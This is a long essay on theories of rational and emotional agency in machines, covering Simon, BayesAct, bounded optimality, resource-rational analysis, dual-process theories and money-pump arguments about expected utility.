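*Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (Simon, 1967) gives emotion a very different role. It describes the mind as a processor that can do only a few things at a time and works through a hierarchy of goals. A person walking to the 1400 block, for example, steps with the left foot and then the right until the block ends, crosses the road, and repeats this until they reach the 1400 block. Such a processor does not need emotion to do this, to serve several needs, or to apply several standards to one goal. It can put needs in a queue, so that hunger waits until the walk is over. Simon's example of applying several standards is a gentleman who wants dinner but will eat only cooked food, legally obtained, with a knife and fork.

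But some needs are too urgent to wait until the current task is finished. A pedestrian who hears a car horn has to jump out of the way before reaching the end of the block. Simon therefore added a process that monitors urgent needs almost continuously and can interrupt the current task. He thought this process had the properties people usually ascribe to emotion. The triggers he listed were sudden events such as a loud noise, bodily needs such as hunger, and memories that arouse anxiety.

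An interrupt changes which task the agent works on, whereas in BayesAct feelings are always present and influence how the agent carries out a task and what it expects other people to do. Their influence can also be stronger or weaker. Hoey and MacKinnon write that the emotional system "automatically and softly kicks in" as the future becomes less certain.

Any machine that acts in real time needs a way to interrupt what it is doing, and ordinary computers already have one. If emotion were only an interrupt, as in Simon's account, an ideally rational agent could have it without becoming less rational, and few people would object to the claim that machines need it. Simon wrote that his subject was human behaviour, not what computers can do. Hoey and MacKinnon make the much bolder claim that a machine needs an affective layer that helps determine what it does.

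### What the simulations reproduce

Hoey and MacKinnon apply their theory to three well-known effects in human psychology. One comes from an experiment on fairness by the psychologist Kees van den Bos. Some participants could give an opinion on how to divide a payment and others could not. Half of each group first answered questions about how it felt to be uncertain. Having a say made people feel better, especially those who had been thinking about uncertainty.

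To reproduce this result, Hoey and MacKinnon label the first kind of participant a "student" and the uncertain kind an "anxious student". They then use only the equations of affect control theory to calculate how good each would feel. Having a say raises the ordinary student's score from 1.5 to 1.94 and the anxious student's from −0.84 to 2.31. The pattern matches the experiment, but they chose the labels knowing the result, and the calculation does not use the somatic transform.

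The somatic transform does appear in the example of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash. In the experiment described, teenage girls received one of two records they had valued about equally, and afterwards thought more highly of the one they had. The simulation uses phones instead of records. A person receives a phone and is 80% sure it is bad, but also feels like a good person, and good people expect to have good things. Combining this belief with that feeling lowers the probability that the phone is bad from 0.8 to 0.34.

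The result depends heavily on how sure the person is of being good. If the standard deviation of that feeling falls from 1.23 to 0.5, the probability that the phone is bad drops to 0.00024. Self-confidence seems unlikely to make anybody that certain about a phone they had just thought was bad. The simplified model probably gives feelings too much influence because it leaves out any further evidence about the phone itself.

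Hoey and MacKinnon's third example is conformity. In Solomon Asch's experiments, people often gave an obviously wrong answer after everyone else in the group had given it. In the simulation, a participant starts with a probability of 0.1 that the correct answer is wrong, and this rises to 0.67 after five other people reject it. Hoey and MacKinnon explain the change as a retreat from explicit reasoning to feelings about the group. But they also assume that each group member picks the right answer 85% of the time. If that is equally true whichever answer is right, ordinary Bayesian updating alone would raise the probability from 0.1 to more than 0.99 after five rejections. The participant's feelings therefore seem to slow conformity in this simulation rather than cause it.

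A further account of BayesAct, published by its developers in 2021, keeps the examples of fairness and dissonance but replaces conformity with a judicial decision. It draws on an experiment in which participants decided whether to suspend a student accused of cheating. More of them acquitted her if the experimenters had made them sympathetic to her. The affect control equations give a similar result. Forgiving a student causes less deflection than convicting her when the juror is sympathetic, and more when the juror is not. If the juror sees her as a delinquent, convicting causes less deflection whether or not the juror is sympathetic. The developers acknowledge that a few pairs of labels cannot be conclusive.

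The 2021 account also proposes a proper test, in which experimenters would vary how uncertain people feel and check whether their emotions change gradually, as BayesAct predicts. But it presents BayesAct as a model of human decisions and does not repeat the claim that artificial intelligence needs an affective layer. No simulation in either account compares how well a machine with feelings and a machine without them do in the same human group.

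### From human feelings to machines

The case for giving machines an affective layer therefore rests on three general arguments, which Hoey and MacKinnon state briefly. The computational argument is that an agent cannot keep track of every combination of the people it may meet and the things they may do, so it needs a simpler summary. The evolutionary argument, which they take from the sociologist Jonathan Turner, is that emotional communication helped early humans form stronger groups and has lasted, so it should also be useful in groups that include machines. The social argument is that groups survive better if their members cooperate in social dilemmas, and shared feelings can keep them cooperating.

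All three depend on the idea that shared feelings save effort. Hoey and MacKinnon imagine a world in which people and actions are simply good or bad. If everybody expects good people to do good things, nobody has to plan for a good person doing something bad. When that does happen, the surprise prompts the observer to consider explicitly whether the person is less good, or the action less bad, than they had assumed. This saves effort only if other people have the same expectations and mostly live up to them. A newcomer who ignores them will be hard for everybody else to predict.

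This suggests an argument that does not depend on the machine's own limits. Even if a superintelligence could work out every combination, the people around it could not. They would still use their feelings to predict what it would do, and would find it tiring or frightening if it kept surprising them. So it would have good reason to act as they expected. But a good model of their feelings might be enough for this, without feelings of its own.

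BayesAct's intended uses leave the same question open. Hoey and colleagues describe a tutoring program whose actions each have two parts, what it does and how it does it. The program can set the same exercise as a command, which scores (−0.1, 1.3, 1.6), or as a suggestion, which scores (1.8, 1.4, 0.8). Some students respond better to a challenge and others to encouragement.

Hoey and MacKinnon also want to help carers of people with Alzheimer's disease, which damages explicit reasoning more than emotional understanding. A mother with the disease may not recognise her son but still remember how being with him should feel. A program could remind a carer that a new resident used to be a teacher, and so may respond better to questions than to instructions. The program could do this with all its knowledge of feelings stored in an explicit table.

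### Related criticisms of pure rationality

In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) goes further than Hoey and MacKinnon by questioning whether intelligence can be separated from emotion. She draws on research into embodied cognition, the view that thinking depends on perception, action and emotion. In human intelligence, she argues, emotions, desires and a sense of self are tightly integrated with common sense. She therefore rejects Bostrom's thought experiment about a superintelligence that uses up the Earth's resources to make paperclips, arguing that it assumes a machine could be superintelligent without human common sense.

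Mitchell's evidence is about human beings, so it does not settle whether engineers could build a mind that works differently. Her reply to Bostrom is also weaker than it looks, because a paperclip maker might understand that people would object and not care. Since 2021, AI systems have become far more capable without having bodies, which counts against the idea that high intelligence requires a body. They are a less clear test of her view about emotion, because many of them learned from text written by people, which contains human feelings and biases.

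In *Relational Artificial Intelligence*, Dignum (2022) objects to the rational ideal on social grounds. She writes that AI researchers have mostly pictured an agent as an individual who picks the best means to a given end. This suits tasks for which all the necessary information is available, but it fits most human behaviour much less well, since people rely on quick decisions, habits and social conventions. She also argues that an agent among people cannot optimise utility, because nobody fully knows the utility function.

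In principle, decision theory can address that last point. An econ could assign probabilities to the different things people might want and choose the action with the best expected result. Dignum makes a stronger argument when she says that AI systems change the society they act in, and that current designs mostly fail to account for this. For example, a machine that learned what people wanted last year may have helped to change what they want now.

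Her remedy is a "relational" approach that draws on feminist ethics and on Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which a person's identity is rooted in their connections with others. She shares Hoey and MacKinnon's interest in socio-technical systems, but does not ask for machines with feelings. She describes AI systems as tools, and wants the people and organisations around them to take responsibility for what the systems do. Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, similarly argues that more computing power will not be enough for general intelligence, which also depends on institutions, incentives and passing knowledge between generations. An agent could have all of these around it and still be ideally rational.

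### Is a BayesAct agent itself an econ?

The most awkward objection to BayesAct is that an agent that implemented it perfectly would, by definition, be an econ. BayesAct is a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model from decision theory. The agent cannot see the true state of the world, so it assigns probabilities to the possible states. It then looks for the actions with the highest expected total reward, counting later rewards somewhat less than earlier ones.

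Feelings even appear in the reward. In the 2013 version, Hoey and colleagues add two terms together:

R = Rₓ + Rₛ, where Rₛ ∝ −(f − τ)²

Rₓ is the reward for the practical goal, such as getting a student to pass a test, and Rₛ is a penalty that grows with deflection. Suppose that giving an order instead of a suggestion would add 2 units of expected exam success but increase the deflection penalty by 3 units. The tutor would make the suggestion because that maximises expected reward. Hoey and colleagues say that the right balance between the two terms needs further study, but whatever the balance, the tutor is an econ that values emotional consistency.

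Hoey and MacKinnon could reply that they are criticizing an agent that is both decision-theoretically rational and fully denotative, and that BayesAct is not fully denotative. In their model, feelings make the search for a good action manageable by steering it towards actions that other people would expect. They distinguish this from changing the utility function directly, but allow that it "could be viewed as a modification to expected utility".

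This reply is fair, but it weakens the argument considerably. If feelings are part of the reward, an agent can have an affective layer and still be an econ, which is consistent with Omohundro. If feelings only steer the search, they are a heuristic, and a machine with more computing power might need them less. Either way, Hoey and MacKinnon should not claim, as they do in their social argument, that coordination departs from decision-theoretic rationality. It departs from the narrower idea of an agent that cares only about its own material payoff.

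A further problem is that BayesAct relies on feelings when explicit predictions are poor, and a superintelligence would presumably make very good ones. Under the model, a superintelligence would then act mostly on calculation, and Hoey and MacKinnon expect agents that do so to defect. They could answer that it would live among equally capable agents, whose behaviour would stay hard to predict however much computing power it had. That may be true in a society of powerful machines, but it is less convincing for a single superintelligence among people, because it could predict them much more easily than they could predict it.

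## The case that the best design depends on the machine's limits

Omohundro disagrees with Hoey and MacKinnon about which design a powerful machine will need. A third group of researchers think the question has no general answer, because the best program depends on the machine's hardware and the problems it has to solve. A phone and a data centre that each have a minute to study the same chess position should use different methods. The computer scientists Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), turned this view into a mathematical standard called bounded optimality.

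### The best program for a given machine

Russell and Subramanian start with the econ, which they call a perfectly rational agent. Suppose it plays tournament chess on an ordinary personal computer. At every instant it would make the move with the best expected result, but no real program can do that, because working out the move takes time. A program could instead search every line of play to the end of the game and eventually return the right move. They call this calculative rationality, and they point out that the answer might arrive 10⁵⁰ times too late, so the program would lose on time.

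An obvious repair is to have the program find, for each move, the best combination of calculations to run and action to take, which Russell and Subramanian call metalevel rationality. But choosing the calculations is itself a calculation, and often a harder one than the original problem. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) describes the regress that follows. An agent that subtracts a penalty for evaluating a plan from the plan's utility has a new problem to solve, which carries a penalty of its own, and so on. *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* proves that three central versions of the problem are computationally hard. Savage had met the same difficulty with his bet on a remote digit of π.

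Russell and Subramanian avoid the regress by asking for the best program instead of the best action or the best train of thought. In symbols, the bounded-optimal program is

argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l that the machine M can run

Here E is the environment, or a set of environments weighted by their probabilities, and V is the expected utility of the outcome when M runs l in E. A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold any one of 2^(2²⁶) programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Few of these programs play legal chess, but at least one has the best expected score against a given set of opponents under a given time limit, and that program is bounded-optimal. A bounded-optimal program always exists, but usually no program the machine can run is perfectly rational.

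The program does not have to justify its own thinking, because a designer or a learning process has selected it. But selecting the best program is still difficult. Russell and Subramanian admit that they can't identify the best chess program for their eight-megabyte machine, and the designer of one of Omohundro's rationally-shaped systems would have the same problem.

Like Omohundro's automata, a bounded-optimal program doesn't have to contain explicit beliefs or the utility function its designer uses to judge it. It may even make choices that no single utility function could describe, if every program that avoided them would do worse overall.

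### When a quick answer is worth having first

Russell and Subramanian worked out the best program for a very simple kind of machine. The machine has a set of procedures, each of which takes a fixed time and produces an answer of known average quality. It runs some of them in sequence, then acts on the best answer it has found.

If the machine knows exactly when it will have to act, it should run only the best procedure that finishes in time. If it has no deadline but each second of delay lowers the result's value by a fixed amount c, it should run only the procedure with the highest value of q − ct, where q is quality and t is running time. In both cases, running a quicker procedure as well would only use up time.

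An unpredictable deadline can change this. In one of Russell and Subramanian's examples, the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next ten seconds. One procedure takes five seconds and produces an answer of quality 0.5. If the machine runs only this procedure, it beats the deadline half the time, so the expected quality is 0.25. Another procedure takes two seconds and produces an answer of quality 0.2. Running it first gives the machine a fallback but delays the better answer. The machine then has a 0.5 chance of having only the weaker answer at the deadline and a 0.3 chance of having the better one, so the expected quality is again 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25.

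If the quick procedure took one second instead of two, the total would be 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.30, and using both procedures would score higher than using either alone. With two procedures and a deadline like this one, the quick procedure is worth including only if it produces more quality per second than the slow one.

Russell and Subramanian tested the idea on a simulated mail sorter. A neural network reads the postcode on each letter, and the next letter arrives at an unpredictable time. If no network has finished by then, the current letter goes into a reject bin. The sorter's designers can choose from 40 networks, and the slower ones are more accurate. At about six letters a minute, the best sequence of networks outperformed the best single network by about 7% on the same hardware. The advantage grew as arrival times became more variable.

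This is good evidence that a limited machine in an unpredictable environment can gain from having more than one way to reach a decision, but not that it needs exactly two. Russell and Subramanian recommend "a variety of default behaviours of graded sophistication", and their method uses as many procedures as are worth running.

The designer does not need to know the procedures in advance, since the machine can learn them. Suppose each learned procedure is within ε of the best one of its size, and the machine's estimate of each procedure's quality is within δ of the truth. Russell and Subramanian prove that the resulting program falls short of the bounded-optimal one by at most ε + 2δ. They doubt that exact bounded optimality will yield many general results, so they also define a weaker version in which constant factors in speed do not matter, as in the usual measures of an algorithm's efficiency.

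### When to stop thinking

A machine that can keep thinking needs a way to decide when to stop. *Learning to select computations* (2017) uses a definition that Russell and Eric Wefald gave in 1991. The value of a computation is the improvement in the decision that the agent can expect from doing it and then continuing in the best way, minus the cost of all that computing. The agent should keep thinking only while some computation has a positive value.

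Suppose a delivery robot must choose between route A, which takes 30 minutes, and route B, which is equally likely to take 20 or 44. Route B averages 32 minutes, so with no more information the robot would take A. It has enough traffic data to simulate B and find out how long it will take, but running the simulation would delay the robot by 3 minutes. Half the time, the simulation would show that B is 10 minutes quicker, so the expected saving is 5 minutes. The value of the computation is 5 − 3 = 2 minutes, so the robot should run it. If the simulation took 6 minutes, the delay would exceed the expected saving, and the robot should take A without running it.

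If B could only take 31 or 33 minutes, the simulation would be worthless even if it were instant, because the robot would choose A whatever it learned. Thinking has value only when it might change the decision, no matter how uncertain the agent is.

The definition includes what the agent will do next because a calculation can be useless alone but valuable as part of a series. Suppose A takes 25 minutes and B has two stretches, each equally likely to take 10 or 22 minutes. Simulating one stretch takes half a minute. Even if the robot finds that one stretch is quick, B will average 26 minutes, so the robot would still choose A. An agent that looked only one calculation ahead would therefore see no benefit and stop. But there is a one in four chance that both stretches are quick, which would save 5 minutes, so the full plan saves an average of 1.25 minutes before counting thinking time. The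 robot simulates the second stretch only if the first is quick, so it spends an average of 0.75 minutes thinking and gains half a minute overall.

Working all this out also takes time. With so little at stake, the robot might have done better to leave. *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning* (2021) treats this as dividing limited resources between solving a problem and deciding how to solve it, and finds that it is sometimes best to devote little or nothing to the deciding. A practical machine will therefore often use a fixed rule about when to think hard, and the rule will sometimes be wrong.

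### Human shortcuts as good use of a limited brain

Psychologists have applied the same idea to people. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, argue that many apparent failings of human judgment are what we should expect from a mind that makes good use of limited time and computing power. The method starts with a task, a set of strategies the brain could plausibly run, and an estimate of the time and computation each would use. The researcher works out which strategy has the highest expected utility after subtracting a penalty for its expected use of those resources, and compares it with what people do. If they differ, the researcher revises the assumptions and tries again.

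The method can explain a failing called anchoring, the tendency for people's estimates to stay close to a number they have just had in mind, even an irrelevant one. *Précis of Beyond Bounded Rationality* (Lieder, 2020) models estimation as a series of small adjustments away from that number. In the simulation, the starting number no longer mattered after 250 adjustments. But each adjustment takes time, and it is best to stop early, while the estimate is still biased. The model predicts that the bias will grow when the penalty for taking time is higher and shrink when the penalty for errors is higher, and two experiments confirmed this.

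Another is the habit of overestimating how often extreme events happen. Lieder supposes that a person judges an action by imagining a few of its possible outcomes. With so few, the best policy is to imagine each outcome o in proportion to

p(o) · |u(o) − ū|

where p is its probability, u is its utility and ū is the average utility of past events. Suppose an investment has a 99% chance of gaining 10 and a 1% chance of losing 1,000, and past events have averaged 0. The weights are 9.9 for the gain and 10 for the loss, so the investor should spend about half their imagined outcomes on something with a 1% chance of happening. The investor then corrects for having imagined it so often, but some bias remains when the outcomes imagined are few. An onlooker might call this investor anxious, although the formula contains nothing except probabilities and utilities.

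Lieder also used a computer to search for good strategies in a gambling task with seven bets. Looking at one possible payoff cost the equivalent of one cent, and the highest payoff was 25 cents. In one version, where one outcome was much more likely than the rest, the best strategy was to check the bets' payoffs for that outcome one at a time and take the first bet that reached about 16 cents. Like Simon's house seller, this player stops at the first offer that is good enough. People used the strategy very often in the conditions that favoured it.

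The method's weakness is that a researcher who adjusts the assumed limits after a failed prediction could make almost any behaviour look like a sensible use of resources. The successful predictions about anchoring count against this worry, as does evidence that people sometimes fall short of resource-rationality. Across several versions of the gambling task, Lieder found that people were at most 88% as resource-rational as they could have been.

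If the theory is right, it gives little reason to build human shortcuts into machines. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020) traces people's error-prone heuristics to their limited computing resources, which differ from a machine's. There is no reason to make a program stop at the first good bet if it can inspect all seven for a thousandth of a cent.

### One system, two or many

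In *A Rational Reinterpretation of Dual Process Theories*, Milli, Lieder and Griffiths (2021) use a trade-off to explain why a mind should have two systems, one fast and one slow, rather than one or many. With more systems, the mind can match its effort more closely to each problem, but it also needs more time and effort to choose the right system.

*When Does Bounded-Optimal Metareasoning Favor Few Cognitive Systems?* (Milli, Lieder and Griffiths, 2017), an earlier version of the work, studies this trade-off in a single choice between two alternatives and in planning when the results of each action are uncertain. The agent can't fine-tune how much it thinks. It can only choose from a limited set of systems that do different amounts of computing. Milli and colleagues ask how many systems the best agent would have and what they would be like.

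A much simpler model shows why the answer varies. Suppose 60% of an agent's problems are easy and best given 1 second of thought, 20% are best given 5 seconds, and 20% are best given 9. Thinking too briefly causes mistakes and thinking too long wastes time, so suppose the agent loses one point for each second above or below the best time. An agent with one system does best to spend 1 second on everything, and loses 0.2 × 4 + 0.2 × 8 = 2.4 points per problem on average. With a 1-second system and a 9-second system, it loses only 0.8, all of it on the 5-second problems. With three systems it loses nothing. But suppose each system after the first also loses the agent points by making it harder to choose which system to use. The table adds these to the points lost on the problems themselves.

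| Cost of choosing, per extra system | One system | Two systems | Three systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | **2.4** | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| 1 point | 2.4 | **1.8** | 2.0 |
| 0.5 points | 2.4 | 1.3 | **1.0** |

The best number of systems also depends on how much the problems vary. If the best times for the three kinds of problem were 4, 5 and 6 seconds, a single 4-second system would lose only 0.6 points. With a 1-point penalty for an extra system, the agent would then do best with one system, although it did best with two when the problems varied more.

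Milli and colleagues reach the same general conclusion in their more detailed models. The best number of systems depends on how variable the environment is and how hard it is to tell which system to use for a given problem. When two systems are best, one is fast and error-prone and the other is slow and accurate. Under a plausible range of conditions, the fast one does not deliberate at all.

Milli and colleagues argue that having more ways of thinking has drawbacks even if people fall into one or another by habit rather than weighing them up. A learner with more options takes longer to discover which one suits which problem, and makes more bad choices along the way.

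Their result shows that two systems can be the best design, but it doesn't show that people have two for this reason. It also gives no fixed number for a superintelligence. If better hardware made it easy to choose between systems, the best machine might have dozens. If it made thinking so fast that overthinking no longer mattered, the machine could use its slowest and most accurate system for everything. In the simple model, the 9-second system would then lose nothing on any problem. That machine would be closer to Omohundro's ideal, but only because its environment never required a faster answer.

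### Fast and slow modes in machines

AI researchers have built many systems that combine quick and slow processing. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, uses neural networks to suggest promising moves and evaluate positions quickly. A slower search then plays out the consequences of those moves. In its successor, AlphaGo Zero, the search results also train the network, so it learns to immediately suggest moves that once took a long search to find.

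Many language models can also either answer immediately or first write out a long chain of intermediate steps, which takes more computing but often helps with hard problems. *A Survey of Efficient Reasoning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes several attempts to get the benefits of both. Dualformer was trained on examples with parts of the reasoning randomly removed, so that it would learn to manage with more or less of it. System-1.x has a separate controller that estimates how difficult each part of a maze is and assigns it to the fast or the slow mode. The user sets how much the controller favours each mode. A similar switch for questions about images selects the mode based on how unclear the image is.

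The survey notes that researchers can train such switches effectively in well-defined settings like mazes, where they can label the training examples. An ordinary request to an assistant is harder to label. "Is this contract fair?" could need one sentence of thought or an afternoon of it, and the model may have to do much of the thinking before it can tell how much it needs.

Systems that carry out long tasks have the same problem at every step. In *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026) propose ways to measure how well language-model agents manage their work. They count it as a failure if an agent runs its full reasoning procedure on a simple query, or takes as many steps on easy tasks as on hard ones. They write that the usual frameworks for building agents lack a layer that monitors the whole task and adjusts the effort.

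Part of the difficulty, Upreti and colleagues conclude, is that a model may have signals of its own reliability and still not use them to choose what to do. They cite findings that a model's stated confidence correlates with whether it is right, but also a test of sixteen models from eight laboratories in which self-knowledge often failed to carry over to new problems or to improve with feedback. Their own paper defines measurements and leaves the experiments for later, so it doesn't establish how common the problem is. A model with this problem has some of the information it needs to estimate the value of further computation, but the estimate doesn't control when it stops.

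None of these mechanisms requires affect, because the information they handle is all denotative. The mail sorter's quickest network reads postcodes, AlphaGo's networks estimate which moves are promising and who is likely to win, and the maze controller estimates difficulty.

Bounded optimality doesn't rule out emotion, since the best program for some machine that operates among people might include an affective layer. People combine quick feelings with slow reasoning, but this doesn't show that the best program would too, because the machine's hardware differs from the human brain.

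### Whether people have two systems

Psychologists also disagree about whether people have two systems. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a survey of fast AI models, traces several versions of two-system theory. Seymour Epstein's 1994 version contrasts a rational system free of emotion with an automatic one driven by it. This resembles the contrast between calculation and feeling in Hoey and MacKinnon's work. Other versions put more weight on speed, effort or consciousness.

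Critics doubt the theory's assumption that these features go together. In *Two Is Not Always Better Than One*, the psychologists Gideon Keren and Yaacov Schul question whether two-system theories are coherent and whether the evidence supports them. Their objection, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* summarises it, is that a process can be fast yet deliberate, or slow yet automatic. In *System-1 and System-2 realized within the Common Model of Cognition*, Conway-Smith and West (2023) describe a tired student at a conference who feels nervous, notices the fatigue and struggles to stay awake. The struggle takes effort, a supposed mark of System 2, but an unspoken feeling drives it. They conclude that the supposed marks of the two systems form a spectrum, and that confusion about the distinction has hindered attempts to copy it into AI.

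De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, accepts that some thinking is intuitive and some deliberate, but disputes the assumption that people can reach certain answers only through deliberation. In one of his examples, people win a prize if they draw a red marble from one of two trays. The small tray has 10 marbles, 1 of them red, and the large tray has 100, 9 of them red. The small tray gives the better chance, 10% against 9%, but people often choose the large one because it has more red marbles. The standard explanation is that people intuitively compare the numbers of red marbles and can compare the ratios only by deliberating.

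Some evidence supported this explanation. People who gave the supposedly deliberate answer to problems like this tended to take longer, and hurrying people often made that answer less common. But later studies and large replications have often found no effect. For choices between helping oneself and helping others, De Neys cites an analysis in which limiting people's deliberation increased generous choices by only 3.1% on average. An effect that small is hard to reconcile with the idea that intuition produces one kind of answer and deliberation the other.

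De Neys also sees a problem in explaining how people know when to switch from intuition to deliberation. If intuition can never produce the answer based on ratios, nothing in a person's intuitive thinking conflicts with choosing the large tray, so they would have to deliberate to discover that they needed to deliberate. Designers of AI systems face a practical version of this problem, which is why a controller that can estimate difficulty with little computation is useful.

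Melnikoff and Bargh (2023) go further than De Neys in their reply to him, arguing that researchers have struggled to explain how the two systems work because the systems do not exist. De Neys's criticisms do not require that conclusion, since he says they apply equally to theories with a single kind of process that varies by degree. He had earlier said that experiments could not settle the debate between single-process and dual-process theories, and that the debate mattered little to science. *Reframing Single- and Dual-Process Theories as Cognitive Models* (2021) answers that this is true only if the debate is about which properties define each kind of thought.

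The dispute most weakens arguments that infer how machines should be designed from how the human mind works. If people do not have two distinct systems, their success is no evidence that a machine should. *Thinking Fast and Slow in AI* (2020), which proposes building AI on the model of the two systems, treats them as metaphors for two broad classes of information processing. On that reading, a designer can combine processing that takes little computation with processing that takes more, without making any claim about the brain. The mathematical results do not depend on the brain either. Even if no human being had two systems, Russell and Subramanian's mail sorter would still gain from its sequence of networks, and Milli and colleagues' results on when two systems are better than one would still hold.

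Hoey and MacKinnon use human psychology as a guide to what machines need. But if people's mix of feeling and calculation reflects the time and energy a human brain needs to think, a machine with different requirements may need a different mix. This objection applies to Hoey and MacKinnon less than the label "dual-process" suggests, because they treat the difference between feeling and thinking as one of degree.

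## Does the threat of exploitation push agents toward expected utility?

A bounded-optimal program may make choices that no single utility function could describe. Omohundro and another AI theorist, Eliezer Yudkowsky, have argued that such a program could easily be exploited. Anyone who noticed the inconsistency could offer it a series of trades that it would accept one by one and that together would be certain to leave it worse off. According to this argument, if very capable machines avoid such trades, they will behave like econs, whatever their hardware.

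Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, sets this out as an argument about artificial general intelligence, by which he means AI that is at least roughly comparable to people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. It has three premises:

- **Exploitability.** If an agent's preferences violate any axiom of expected utility theory, some series of trades would lead it to a guaranteed loss.
- **Avoidance.** Artificial general intelligence will not be open to exploitation of this kind.
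- **Informativeness.** Knowing that a machine behaves as if it maximised expected utility helps us predict what it will do.

The first two premises, together with a mathematical theorem, imply that the machine will behave as if it maximised expected utility. The third makes that conclusion useful. Bales rejects all three, but he thinks a weaker argument survives.

### The axioms and the theorem

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem assumes four axioms about an agent's preferences among gambles. Completeness requires that, given any two gambles, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C. Continuity rules out outcomes so good or so bad that any chance of them, however small, would settle the agent's choice. Independence requires that mixing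 the same chance of a third outcome into two gambles doesn't change the agent's preference between them.

Some utility function describes an agent's preferences if and only if the agent satisfies all four conditions. Philosophers call this type of result a representation theorem.

An example shows where the utilities come from. Suppose an agent would rather visit Rome than Paris, and Paris than stay at home. We can give Rome a utility of 1 and home a utility of 0. If the agent satisfies the axioms, there is some gamble between Rome and home that it likes exactly as much as a certain trip to Paris. If that gamble gives a 0.7 chance of Rome, Paris has a utility of 0.7. Independence then lets us replace Paris with this gamble inside any larger gamble, so an even chance of Paris or home is worth the same as a 0.35 chance of Rome and a 0.65 chance of home.

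Thornley (2023) points out in *There are no coherence theorems* that the theorem doesn't mention losses or exploitation. He finds similar gaps in other results that AI theorists have cited. "Dutch book" arguments involve guaranteed losses, but they constrain an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem shows that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid certain needless losses, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. The first premise therefore needs separate arguments that violating each axiom leads to losses.

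### How a money pump works

Philosophers call such arguments money pumps. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, gives the example of a job candidate in 1955 who is offered a full professorship at $5,000. The dean could also offer an associate professorship at $5,500 or an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers the more prestigious job when the salaries are $500 apart, but the better-paid job when they are $1,000 apart. The candidate's preferences are therefore circular, with full preferred to associate, associate to assistant, and assistant to full.

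The candidate pays the dean a $20 bribe to exchange the full professorship for the assistant one, another $20 to move up to associate, and a third $20 to get the full professorship back. The candidate now has the original contract and $60 less, and the dean can start again.

A candidate who knew what was coming would see that accepting the second swap leads to the third, and so to paying $60 for the job they started with. They would pay once for the assistant professorship, which they prefer to the original offer, and decline the second swap.

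But the dean can reverse the order. He asks for $20 to let the candidate keep the full professorship. If the candidate refuses, he will offer to exchange it for the associate post, and if they refuse that too, for the assistant post. The candidate reasons backwards. At the last offer they would take the assistant post. They prefer the associate post to that, so they would accept the second offer. And they prefer the full professorship, even minus $20, to the associate post, so they pay now. Foresight leads them to pay for a job they could have kept for free by refusing to pay and then refusing both exchanges.

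Gustafsson constructs a similar money pump for independence. Many people would choose $1 million for certain over an even chance of $3 million, but a one-in-three chance of $3 million over a two-in-three chance of $1 million. This violates independence, because the second choice is the first with a one-in-three chance of getting nothing added to both options.

Suppose someone with these preferences holds a ticket that has a two-in-three chance of surviving a first draw, and then an even chance of winning $3 million. A dealer says he will offer $1 million for the ticket if it survives the first draw, unless the holder pays him $10 now to go away. The holder knows they would accept the offer, which would turn the ticket into a two-in-three chance of $1 million. They like that less than the original ticket, so they pay the $10.

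The holder could save the $10 by deciding in advance to refuse the $1 million and then sticking to that plan. Gustafsson argues that a rational agent can't avoid the loss this way, because it should consider only the options still open to it. But Bales is asking what machines will do, and even if Gustafsson is right about rationality, an engineer might well build a machine that sticks to its plans.

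### No pump for continuity

Nobody has found a money pump for continuity. Gustafsson's example of a violation is someone who prefers two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but will not accept any risk of death for the second bar. Such a person would pay a penny to remove a risk of death, whether it was one in ten or one in a trillion. This is not a guaranteed loss, because the person gets some safety for the penny, though paying the same amount in both cases may look odd. Gustafsson calls this only "almost a money-pump argument".

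A machine could violate continuity in a way its owners would welcome. If it always chose the safer plan, and compared profits only between equally safe plans, it would not accept any extra danger for any finite profit. It would not be an econ in the strict sense, but no trader could exploit it for a sure loss.

Bales sees no reason to assume that advanced machines would avoid the penny payments anyway. A machine that cared about suffering in proportion to the number of people affected might treat infinite suffering as infinitely bad, and would then pay a fixed amount to avoid any chance of it. A swindler might try to exploit this by promising infinite benefits in return for £100, but the machine would have to consider whether that was the best use of the money, given that the swindler might be lying. Bales thinks continuity is a reasonable simplifying assumption, provided nobody claims that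 the threat of exploitation has established it.

### Agents with gaps in their preferences

Thornley's main target is completeness. Someone offered a Fabergé egg or their long-lost wedding album may not prefer either one to the other. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it. If they still have no preference, they have what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and their preferences are incomplete.

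A trader can exploit a gap in an agent's preferences. Suppose an agent owns the egg and a dollar. It might trade both for the album, since it does not prefer them to the album. It might then trade the album for the egg alone, since it has no preference there either, and end up a dollar poorer with nothing to show for it.

However, the agent's preferences do not force it to make either trade. Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing an option that is worse than one the agent has already turned down. Under this policy, an agent that has traded the egg and the dollar for the album refuses to trade the album for the egg alone. He argues that the policy protects the agent from every money pump for completeness and never makes it act against its preferences. His proof assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that the agent knows in advance which trades it will face, and that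 it can reason backwards from later choices to earlier ones.

Gustafsson's more elaborate pump does force a loss on an agent with gaps, but it relies on his principle that only the options still open matter. Under that principle, the agent ignores the egg and the dollar once it holds the album. Thornley's agent takes them into account, so the pump fails. Thornley's reply also affects the other axioms, since Gustafsson's arguments for full transitivity and for the version of independence that the theorem needs both assume completeness. The pump against circular preferences does not assume completeness, so the reply does not affect it.

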